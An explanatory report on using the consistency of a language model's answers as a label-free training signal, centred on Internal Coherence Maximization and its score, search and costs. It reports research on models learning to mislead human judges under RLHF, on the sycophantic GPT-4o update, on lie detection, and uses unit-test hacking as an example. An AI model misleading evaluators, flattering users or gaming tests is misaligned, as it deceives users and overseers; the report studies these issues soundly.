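# Using the consistency of a language model's answers across related questions as a training signal

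## What does it mean for a model's answers to be consistent across questions?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Someone who has seen a model's answers to several related questions can often predict its answer to the next one. Some researchers want to use this regularity as a training signal, to improve a model without needing people to supply the correct answers.

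Suppose a model has labeled 17 + 25 = 42 true, 17 + 25 = 32 false, 8 × 7 = 56 true and 9 × 6 = 52 false. A person who saw these labels would guess that the model is labeling correct arithmetic as true, and would expect it to label 36 + 48 = 84 true as well. The model can make the same prediction. If we show it the four labeled sums followed by the new one, it might give "true" a probability of 95%. If we shuffle the labels, so that 17 + 25 = 32 is labeled true and 8 × 7 = 56 is labeled false, they no longer follow a clear pattern, and the probability might fall to 50%. (These percentages are invented.) The gap between the two probabilities is the signal, and we can measure it without knowing what 36 + 48 is.

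### Labels, probabilities and training

A language model writes in small pieces, roughly words, and before each piece it computes a probability for everything that could come next. If the text so far ends in "I think this claim is", the probabilities of "True" and "False" show how strongly the model favours each label. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) puts all its main tasks into this form. The claim can be a solution to an arithmetic problem, an answer to a question that invites a common misconception, or a verdict on which of two chatbot replies is more helpful. A few-shot prompt shows the model some labelled examples before the new case, and a many-shot prompt shows it dozens or hundreds.

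Scoring a set of labels means combining many probabilities. Multiplying thousands of them gives a number too small for a computer to store accurately, so researchers add their logarithms instead. The natural logarithm of 0.95 is about −0.05, of 0.5 about −0.69, and of 0.05 about −3.0. A log probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more predictable the label. Five labels at 95% each sum to −0.26, and five at 50% sum to −3.47. A single label at 5% lowers the total about as much as 58 labels at 95%.

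A pretrained model has learned only to predict text. Companies turn it into an assistant by post-training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in two steps. The first is fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, in this case good responses from humans or existing models. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a separate model trained to imitate human ratings.

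The difference between a pretrained model and an assistant matters for any method that claims to need no human labels. An assistant has usually been trained on many human judgements in post-training, so a fair test of such a method has to start from the pretrained model, as Wen, Ankner and colleagues generally do. They assume that pretraining has already given the model concepts such as mathematical correctness and truthfulness, so further training only has to draw these out, which they call elicitation.

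Researchers check the quality of a set of labels by comparing it with golden labels, the ones a benchmark treats as correct, but golden labels can be wrong too. One benchmark question gives someone 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags there are; the answer key says 2. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined fifteen popular benchmarks and found flaws in at least 5% of GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. The true share could be higher, because they inspected only questions on which at least one model disagreed with the key. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems in its expert-written benchmark of advanced mathematics and removed another 12, according to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). A few percentage points of disagreement with golden labels may therefore come from errors in the benchmark.

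### Four things that go by the name of consistency

"Consistency" has no settled meaning in this field. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found that researchers defined the term to suit their own studies, and that some of these definitions contradict each other. Four meanings are relevant to this report.

One kind of consistency is agreement across repeated samples of the same question. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model asked the same question ten times may answer 42 nine times and 32 once. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models reason through each problem 40 times and kept the most common final answer. This majority voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. They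 hypothesized that different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer more often than mistaken ones do. The vote can therefore pick the correct answer even when most runs are wrong. For example, if the correct answer is 42 and the model reaches it in only 12 of 40 runs, 42 will probably still win if the other 28 answers are scattered over ten different numbers, but it will lose if most of them are 32.

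In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested a broader version of the idea on eight datasets. They asked whether a correct output resembles the model's other outputs more than an incorrect one does, and found the pattern widespread but uneven. They also warn that a difference in averages over a whole dataset is a poor guide to how well the assumption works for a single question, where users need it.

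In the literature, "self-consistency" usually means this agreement between samples. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still covers majority voting under that heading.

A model is consistent under paraphrase if its answer stays the same when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. A model that completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" should not complete "Australia's seat of government is the city of" with "Sydney". In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) wrote 328 such patterns for 38 kinds of fact. They found that every pretrained model they tested had poor consistency, though it was much worse on some kinds of fact than on others. *RoParQ* (2025) scores consistency by taking the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across rewordings of each question, averaging it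 over the dataset, and taking the negative base-2 logarithm of that average. Each extra point on the score means that the average standard deviation has halved.

Logical consistency concerns different questions whose answers constrain one another. If 17 + 25 = 42 is true, 17 + 25 = 32 is not. If reply A is better than reply B, then B is not better than A. Novikova and colleagues list other rules, such as that a statement and its negation must get opposite verdicts, or that a chain of inferences must hold from start to finish. Anyone can check whether answers follow these rules without knowing which answers are right, which makes the rules attractive for training. But the rules are weak, since even a model that marks every sum false follows the first one, because it never marks two different answers to the same sum true.

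Mutual predictability is the property in the opening example. To measure it, we hide one label, show the model all the other labelled examples, and record the log probability it gives the hidden label. We repeat this for every label and add up the results. Mutual predictability can link questions that no rule of logic connects. For example, the sums 17 + 25 = 42 and 8 × 7 = 56 have no logical bearing on each other, but a model that has seen the label on one can still predict the label on the other if it infers a single idea behind both. Mutual predictability has its own weakness, because labelling every example "true" also makes the labels very easy to predict.

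Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the best-developed training method in this area, searches for labels that are both logically consistent and mutually predictable, then fine-tunes the model on them.

### Why anyone wants to do without human labels

People make labelling mistakes, as the benchmark keys show, and a model can learn to copy them. A more awkward problem is that people reward what looks right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward-model procedure described above.) They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then paid people to judge the results, with three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. After training, approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while correctness barely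 changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that the judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one question-answering set-up. For programs, it rose by 18.3 percentage points.

The judges had little time and might have caught more if they'd had longer. But in practice, ratings typically come from individuals working under time limits, so the set-up isn't unfair.

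In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI concluded that such feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and had probably amplified the sycophancy. The update also included other changes, so the clicks were not the only cause.

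People cannot judge some tasks well. Wen, Ankner and colleagues gave five annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was the man's. The annotators were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model trained on the bloggers' own statements of their gender was right about 80% of the time. The researchers chose this task because it has reliable answers that human judges cannot reliably identify, which is rare. Training on the annotators' labels would have kept the model well below the accuracy it could reach.

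Wen, Ankner and colleagues warn in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that if nobody can reliably check the work of future models, standard post-training might teach those models to tell people what they want to hear. Their method doesn't need a person to judge each example, though somebody still has to state the task, for example that the label should mark the more helpful of two replies.

### Consistent and wrong

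A model's answers can be consistent in all four ways and still be false. For example, a model that adds each column but drops the carry would mark 17 + 25 = 32 and 36 + 48 = 74 true, and 17 + 25 = 42 and 36 + 48 = 84 false. Every mark is wrong, but the model could give the same marks on every run and under every rewording. It would never accept two answers to one sum, and each mark would follow from the rest because the same rule produces them all.

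Mutual predictability can avoid this problem, depending on the model. It uses the model's own probabilities, so the no-carry labels score well only if the model picks up the no-carry rule as readily as ordinary addition. That seems unlikely for arithmetic, because the training text contains so much correct arithmetic. It is much less clear that a model would pick up a popular misconception less readily than the truth.

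Real models do make errors that follow a rule. Vendrow and colleagues found several models that named the first event over 85% of the time when asked which of two events came second. After seeing a handful of such answers, an observer could predict the model's next wrong answer with some confidence.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted the errors that models repeat when asked the same question again. It called an error self-consistent if the model's default answer was wrong and 15 further random samples all meant the same thing. Across nine models ranging in size from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Checking whether samples agree would therefore miss a growing share of the larger models' errors. The models date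 from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the trend may not continue.

A detector that measures how much the samples differ in meaning works poorly when a model repeats the same error. On a set of science questions, it ranked a wrong answer from Llama 3.1 8B as more suspicious than a right one about 88% of the time when the errors varied, but only 46% of the time when they were self-consistent, slightly worse than guessing. This is almost inevitable, because an answer that never changes has no variation to measure. Using a second model helps more. Of the questions on which one 14-billion-parameter model was consistently wrong, a larger model from another family consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6%.

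Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, report that more consistent models made more mistakes in one medical setting. They tested whether ten models apply a concept the same way when they produce something and when they check it. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then has to solve its own question. Models that were more consistent on such tests also reproduced more errors from a collection of physician-confirmed errors, even after an adjustment for scores on a medical exam benchmark.

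The link holds across only ten models, and within any one model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on it (p = 0.66). Much of the effect also depends on a single test, in which the model writes a correct answer with an incomplete justification and then judges it. Mancoridis and Hitzig concede that they cannot fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. Their data give a buyer reason not to choose a medical model on the basis of its consistency, but they don't show what happens to a given model when training makes it more consistent.

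## How well do a model's answers predict its answers to related questions?

Forecasts are useful for measuring consistency because the laws of probability determine how some of them must relate. A model that gives an event a 30% chance of happening should give it a 70% chance of not happening, and anyone can check this years before the outcome is known. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants. They scored each violation of a rule from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it scored above 0.2. For an event and its negation, a violation is strong if the two probabilities add up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

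| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewordings of a question get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Running totals never fall, and record times never rise | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last rule is a form of Bayes' rule. Both sides equal the chance that A and B both happen, so they must match. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on the simpler rules but only slightly better on this one. Randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations when the researchers asked the identical question four times.

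They also told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of the negation rule fell to 2.9%, but strong violations under rewording rose to 17.3%, and its answers broke Bayes' rule on 35 of 51 sets of questions, up from 30. The two increases are small enough to be noise, but there was no sign that reducing violations of one rule reduced violations of the others.

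GPT-3.5-turbo was far more consistent when it decided whether to grant bail. Fluri and colleagues made copies of 1,560 suspects' records with more or fewer crimes. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a copy with a worse record. They attribute the low rate to the short case descriptions, which contain so few features that a simple rule covers most cases.

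Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, wanted one score for ten different rules, and used the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. Imagine a forecaster that gives 60% to an event and 60% to its negation. It would pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, exactly one of which will pay out a dollar, so whoever sells it both tickets makes 20 cents whatever happens. The real calculation uses a market whose prices move as the bettor trades. If p is the forecast for an event and q the forecast for its negation, the guaranteed profit is

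V = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

This value is zero when p and q add up to 1. If their sum is off by a given amount, the value is larger when one of the forecasts is close to 0% or 100%. For example, forecasts of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, while forecasts of 89% and 1% give about 0.057, although both sums are ten points away from 100%.

Paleka and colleagues counted any inconsistency of 0.01 or more as a failure. On questions from prediction websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the paraphrase checks, but only 27% of the checks where one event implies another. This threshold is much stricter than the one used for GPT-4 a year earlier, so o1-mini's higher failure rates may not mean it is less consistent.

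More consistent forecasters were usually more accurate. The correlation between overall inconsistency and forecasting error (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the score and the set of questions. Errors on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, predicted forecasting error less well, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.55. The correlations for individual consistency rules varied widely. For the conditional probability rule, the correlation was 0.92 on one set of questions, while for the negation rule it was 0.60 on that set and −0.36 on the other.

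Paleka and colleagues then generated questions logically related to each original question, collected GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for all of them, and adjusted the forecasts until they obeyed a chosen consistency rule. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent under that rule, but not reliably more consistent under other rules or more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly.

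### Facts that work in one direction

A language model can answer a question correctly and still fail the reverse question. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, with 30 wordings of each fact. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the largest GPT-3 model gave the correct name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the correct description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences put the name first, the model failed to give the name from the description, and it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

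The gap between the two orders is smaller for real facts. With ten attempts at each question, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This comparison is less controlled than the one with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text. Pretrained Llama models had the same gap, so it is unlikely that GPT-4 was only refusing to discuss private individuals.

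In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that the reversal curse persists after training on trillions of tokens (the word-pieces that models read), because most facts are rare in any body of text. Training on reversed text as well helped a great deal. The usual way of training is at least partly the cause. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which was trained with a different objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

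The failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues note that a model that reads "A is B" there can easily infer "B is A". This matters for mutual predictability because two facts that training stored separately can still bear on each other when the model reads them together.

### Choices that fit a ranking

Choices between things like a kayak and a horse can follow a pattern, even though logic doesn't determine which is better. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, including "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and made them pick one from each pair. They asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent.

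They then tried to summarise each model's choices with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how strongly the model favours it. Because choices vary, each outcome gets a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The test is whether these numbers predict choices that played no part in the fitting.

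The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x, fell below 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. GPT-4o's ranking also stayed much the same across seven languages and when the wording or option labels changed. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models and that some of the values were disturbing. They calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

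The regularity has held up in newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, on religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a utility function fitted to a fixed list of statements proves little. A model that picks A over B should also pick an improved version of A over B. They built 100 ladders, each with an outcome from Mazeika and colleagues' list in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. They compared every step with 30 outside statements, 20 times each, and checked whether the model ever chose a better step less often than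 a worse one. The share of seven-step sequences with no such reversal averaged 59.5% across 16 model configurations and ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%.

The models could tell which steps were better. Shown two steps of one ladder side by side, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. Their choices against outside statements also followed the ladder in a looser sense. A simple statistical model using the step and the outside statement ranked held-out choices correctly 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when the researchers shuffled the steps. (This measure, the AUC, is the chance that a case where the model chose the ladder statement gets a higher predicted probability than a case where it didn't.)

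A single small dip makes a whole sequence fail the pass rate test, but a sequence that never changes passes. Claude Opus 4.6, which also wrote the ladders, had the highest pass rate, but its choices changed notably little from the bottom of the ladders to the top, so part of its score may come from not responding to the improvements. The pretrained version of GLM-4.5 had the lowest pass rate, but the researchers scored it from its probabilities instead of its written choices. Probabilities almost never tie exactly, so its score was probably lowered by tiny dips that wouldn't appear in a model that gave the same written answer every time.

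Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the pass rate of all three GPT-5.4 models, with the smallest improving most, from 25.3% to 58.2%. But it lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%, so reasoning doesn't reliably help. Larger models weren't reliably better either, since GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning on or off. Pass rates also varied widely by subject. With reasoning on, 89% of sequences about life and species passed, but only 43% about religion and 39% about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models are reproducing real disagreements in their training text. If so, it would be difficult to extract a single answer on a contested moral question.

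### When the question changes form

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) kept the options the same and changed the question, whereas ladders do the reverse. The researchers gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of what a person wants from a flight, an apartment or a hotel, then asked for prices. Suppose a model estimates that this person would pay at most $400 for one flight and $300 for another. If the two flights cost the same, it should also estimate that the second would have to become $100 cheaper for the person to be indifferent between them.

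The two methods often disagreed. Over 15 runs of each question, the gap between them was too large to be chance in 41.7% to 87.5% of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model. The disagreement reversed the recommended choice in only 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons. GPT-5.5's answers disagreed in 40 comparisons and reversed the choice in one, while Claude Opus 4.8's disagreed in 41 and reversed it in six. Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest detectable disagreements, but a single set of values fitted its hotel prices worse than any other model's, so noise in its answers probably hid some of its inconsistency.

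The order of a model's choices therefore seems to change less than the size of its preferences when the question changes. People are also inconsistent about prices, but Ford and colleagues didn't test people, so their results can't show whether models are less consistent.

Zhou and Ackerman used a task less closely related to the original question. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. A panel of other models judged the entries without knowing the outcomes. Entries written for the outcomes the model had ranked high won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

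Entries written after the model was simply urged to do well won 76.8% of the time, so the task could detect a difference in effort. Entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries written for no cause. So outcomes can affect how well a model writes, but the ranking from its forced choices didn't predict when they would.

### Answers about the model itself

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty described its later actions substantially better than the preferences the model stated.

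A model may still have information about itself that an outsider lacks. *Looking Inward* (2024) argues that language models can learn about themselves by introspection, and tests this by checking whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out a weakness in such comparisons, which is that two models trained on different data may differ in ways that make each better at predicting itself. For example, a model that favours short answers might predict short answers for every model, and would then be right about itself more often without any introspection.

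A model's answers may also depend on whether it lied earlier. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed detecting lies by asking the model unrelated questions, without access to its internal workings. Because answers to unrelated questions can't contradict the lie, the method has to rely on a statistical link between lying and later answers. This makes it closer to mutual predictability than to a logical check.

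Label searches such as ICM benefit from the regularity in a model's answers to questions of the same form. On some subjects, a model's other choices on such questions predict a new one well over 90% of the time. Most failures occur when the form changes, which a search over one set of similar questions avoids, but predictions are also less reliable on contested subjects, even within a single form. However, nearly all the recent figures come from assistants, while ICM's main tests start from pretrained models. In Ajayi and colleagues' test, the pretrained GLM-4.5 had an AUC of 79.4%, well below the 91.8% average.

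## How does a model label its own data by maximising consistency?

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) labels a collection of examples by using a formula that can score any proposed set of labels and searching for a set with a high score.

### The score

Call the labelled set D. Each example in it has an input xᵢ, such as a claim about a sum, and a label yᵢ, usually "True" or "False". The mutual predictability of the set is

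P(D) = Σᵢ log P( yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples )

Each term in the sum is the log probability of one hidden label, given all the others.

The second quantity counts broken rules:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

The indicator c is 1 if the labels on examples i and j contradict each other, and 0 if they don't. Here 1 has to mean a contradiction because I(D) is meant to measure inconsistency and is subtracted in the score. However, Wen and colleagues describe c as checking whether two labels are consistent, and their pseudocode for a variant of the method uses 1 for a consistent pair. The double sum includes each pair in both orders, so one contradiction adds 2 to the total.

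The score combines the two:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

The number α sets the weight of predictability relative to the rules, and Wen and colleagues start with α = 50. At that value, one contradictory pair lowers the score by 2 points, about as much as a drop in a single label's probability from 93.7% to 90%. The score therefore depends much more on predictability than on the rules.

P(D) adds up the log probability of each label given all the others, which is different from the log probability of the whole set of labels. To get the latter, the model would predict the first label with no others to go on, the second from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) bases its theory on this step-by-step version and treats ICM's sum as a variant that runs in both directions. The difference can be large. Suppose the model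 would give each of two labels 50% on its own, but 95% once it has seen the other. Step by step, the pair scores log 0.5 + log 0.95, or about −0.74. ICM's sum gives 2 × log 0.95, or about −0.10, because it counts the support each label gets from the other and leaves out the 50% the model gave the first label on its own.

### Where the rules come from

People write the consistency rules for each task. Alpaca is a collection of user requests with two chatbot replies each. Every request yields two claims, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", which can't both be true. In GSM8K, two solutions to one problem can't both be correct if they end in different numbers.

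Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, list the rules they used when testing alternatives to ICM that use less compute. For GSM8K, they added a rule that solutions with the same final number must share a label. This rule is sensible but can be wrong, because a solution can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and Wen and colleagues' golden labels also take the intermediate steps into account.

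TruthfulQA, a test built on common misconceptions, has a more serious problem. In their summary, Wen and colleagues again give the rule that two different answers to one question can't both be correct. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the ICM experiments used a stronger scheme, which divides the answers to each question by their golden labels, then requires all the answers in a group to get the same label and the two groups to get opposite labels.

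For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong answers. A model might be sure that London is wrong but unsure about the other two. Under this scheme, labelling London false also labels Rome and Moscow false. The search still has to work out which group is true, but the groups come from the golden labels, so ICM's results on TruthfulQA are not fully unsupervised. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that this grouping can raise accuracy artificially.

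### Scoring four claims

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check whether other code works, and hacking them means getting them to pass without solving the problem. Claims 1 and 2 contradict each other, and so do claims 3 and 4. We want the labels to be False, True, False, True.

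They give no probabilities for the example, so the ones in this table are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, every label in a row has the same probability.

| Labels on claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | P(D) | I(D) | Score at α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 90% | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 70% | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 50% | −2.77 | 0 | −138.6 |
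| True, True, True, True | 95% | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first three rows all obey the rules, so only predictability separates them. The third row favours honesty in one pair and hacked tests in the other. No single idea explains both choices, so the model can only guess the labels. The second row reverses every label in the first. Its labels also follow a pattern, but a model with an ordinary understanding of "harmless" should find that pattern less natural. The method has no other way to choose between the first row and the second.

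The degenerate labelling in the last row, which calls everything true, scores highest. It breaks the rules in both pairs, for a penalty of 4, but gains more than that because its labels are slightly easier to predict. With these probabilities, the sensible labelling scores higher only if α is below about 18.5. Wen and colleagues used 50, and sometimes 30 or 20.

The outcome also depends on the formula summing the log probabilities. Averaging them instead would give the sensible labelling −5.3 and the empty one −6.6, reversing their order. In a large set, averaging would make the log probabilities count for much less relative to contradictions. With 1,000 labels, a fall of 1 in one label's log probability lowers the score by 50 points if the formula uses the sum but by only 0.05 if it uses the average, while a contradictory pair lowers it by 2 points either way.

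Labelling all four claims "False" could be worse still, because it breaks no rule. If these labels were as predictable as four "True" labels, they would score −10.3, the best of all. Wen and colleagues rule this out when working through the example by assuming that the two labels in each pair must differ. Shrivastava and colleagues do the same for Alpaca by marking the more likely claim in each pair true and the other false. In GSM8K, labelling every solution to a problem "False" has to be allowed, because all the solutions that a model proposes may be wrong.

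### Searching for a good set of labels

A computer can score all 16 possible labellings of four claims. But the GSM8K training set in these experiments has 2,560 examples, and the number of possible labellings has 771 digits, so ICM can't score them all. Instead, it builds up a set of labelled examples gradually, with a method based on simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a standard search technique that sometimes accepts a change for the worse, often at first and rarely later, so that it doesn't get stuck because of an early mistake.

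The search begins by giving random labels to a few examples, typically eight. Wen and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that when the search started with no labels, the model performed close to random guessing because it had too little information about the task. Starting with a label on every example also worked badly, whether the labels were random or the model's own first guesses, because the search often got stuck near its starting point. Eight labels show the model the task without adding much noise, and later steps can correct any that are wrong.

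Each step then goes as follows.

**Choose an example.** The search picks an example at random, and it may pick one that already has a label, which lets it correct earlier mistakes. Unlabelled examples that share a rule with something in the set are given much higher odds, for instance 100 times higher. So once "A is better than B" has a label, "B is better than A" will probably get one soon.

**Label it.** The model reads the rest of the set and the new example, and the search takes whichever label the model finds likelier.

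If the new label contradicts an old one, the search repairs the conflict by trying every consistent combination of labels for the two examples and keeping the one with the best score. It may therefore change the old label instead of the new one.

**Accept or reject.** The search keeps the change if the score after the repair is higher than the score before the step. If the score has fallen, the search may still keep the change, with a probability that depends on the size of the fall and on how long the search has been running.

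Here is one such step using the four claims, again with invented probabilities. Suppose the set contains only claims 2 and 4, both labelled True, and the model gives each label a probability of 80% given the other. The score is −22.3. The search then picks claim 1, "lying is more harmless than honesty". Because both existing labels are True, the model again gives True the higher probability. With all three labels at 85% and one contradiction, between claims 1 and 2, the score would be −26.4. The repair step tries the three combinations that don't make both claims true, and the best is False for claim 1 and True for claim 2. If the three labels are now at 88% each, the score is −19.2, which is higher than the original −22.3, so the search keeps the new label.

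### Why the repair step is there

Wen and colleagues report that maximising the score still left many contradictions in the labels, even though the score penalises them. This can happen because a penalty of 2 points per contradiction is easy to outweigh, as the table shows. The researchers therefore added a step that removes contradictions directly.

Repairing inconsistencies before deciding whether to keep a new label also protects correct new labels. For example, the set may already contain several wrong solutions to one GSM8K problem, all ending in the same number and all marked true. A correct solution marked true would contradict every one of them, and the search would probably reject the new label if it compared scores immediately. Instead, it first checks whether changing the older labels gives a better score.

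Wen and colleagues' text and pseudocode describe the repair differently. In the text, the search selects the best of the consistent options. In the pseudocode, it makes the change only if the score rises. This difference didn't matter in the example with three claims, where the repair raised the score from −26.4 to −19.2. But if all four claims were already marked true, with each label given a probability of 95%, the score would be −14.3. Fixing the first pair would leave one contradiction, and the four labels would then have to average about 94% to beat −14.3, even though they no longer followed a simple pattern. The pseudocode's repair would probably fail, leaving the empty labelling in place, while the text's version would remove the contradictions whatever happened to the score.

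### Temperature

If a step lowers the score, the search accepts it with probability

exp(Δ / T)

where Δ is the change in the score, a negative number, and T is the temperature. At step n the temperature is

T = 10 / (1 + 0.99 · log n)

with a minimum of 0.01. A high temperature makes the search tolerant, and the temperature falls as the steps go by.

| Step | Temperature | Chance of accepting a drop of 5 points |
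|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 61% |
| 10 | 3.05 | 19% |
| 100 | 1.80 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1.28 | 2% |

Most of the cooling happens in the first hundred steps. The temperature then falls so slowly that it would still be about 0.68 after a million steps, so the minimum has no practical effect.

These numbers matter because adding a label tends to lower the score. The score is a sum, and each label contributes a log probability, which is never above zero. In the small example, claims 1, 2 and 4 had a score of −19.2 with each label at 88%. If the search then adds claim 3, correctly labelled false, and all four labels rise to 90%, the set has improved, since it is larger, free of contradictions and more predictable, but its score falls to −21.1. The search would accept this drop 83% of the time at the first step, but only 23% of the time at step 1,000.

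This probably explains why, according to Wen and colleagues, a large α can make the search reject new labels too often, even though it usually gives better labels. They sometimes lowered α to 30 or 20 for this reason, choosing the value by watching how fast the search ran on the training data, without checking any labels against correct ones. At α = 20, the same drop shrinks to 0.8 points, and the search would accept the new label 55% of the time at step 1,000. An averaged score would instead rise from −6.4 to −5.3, so the search would accept the label outright.

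### What the search costs

Wen and colleagues needed an average of 2.0 steps per label on Alpaca, 2.5 on TruthfulQA and 3.9 on GSM8K, measured over 128 examples. Each step takes a lot of compute, because computing P(D) requires running the model once for every label in the set, each time with a different label hidden.

The number of runs therefore grows with the square of the number of examples, as Shrivastava and colleagues point out. If every label succeeded at the first attempt, 256 examples would take about 33,000 runs (1 + 2 + 3 and so on up to 256). At two to four attempts per label, the total is roughly 65,000 to 130,000, and the repair step adds more because it scores each combination it tries. Labelling 256 examples with Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model, took the researchers hours on four high-end Nvidia H200 chips.

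Another limit is the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, because every labelled example has to fit into it. When Wen and colleagues put labelled Alpaca examples into a many-shot prompt, only about 160 of the 2,048 in the training set fitted. Splitting the data into batches makes each prompt shorter and reduces the number of runs. Sixteen separate searches over 128 examples each would together need about a sixteenth of the runs of one search over all 2,048, although labels in different batches could no longer support or contradict each other. Splitting doesn't help when individual examples are very long, so for those Wen and colleagues devised a version that replaces the long prompt with fine-tuning.

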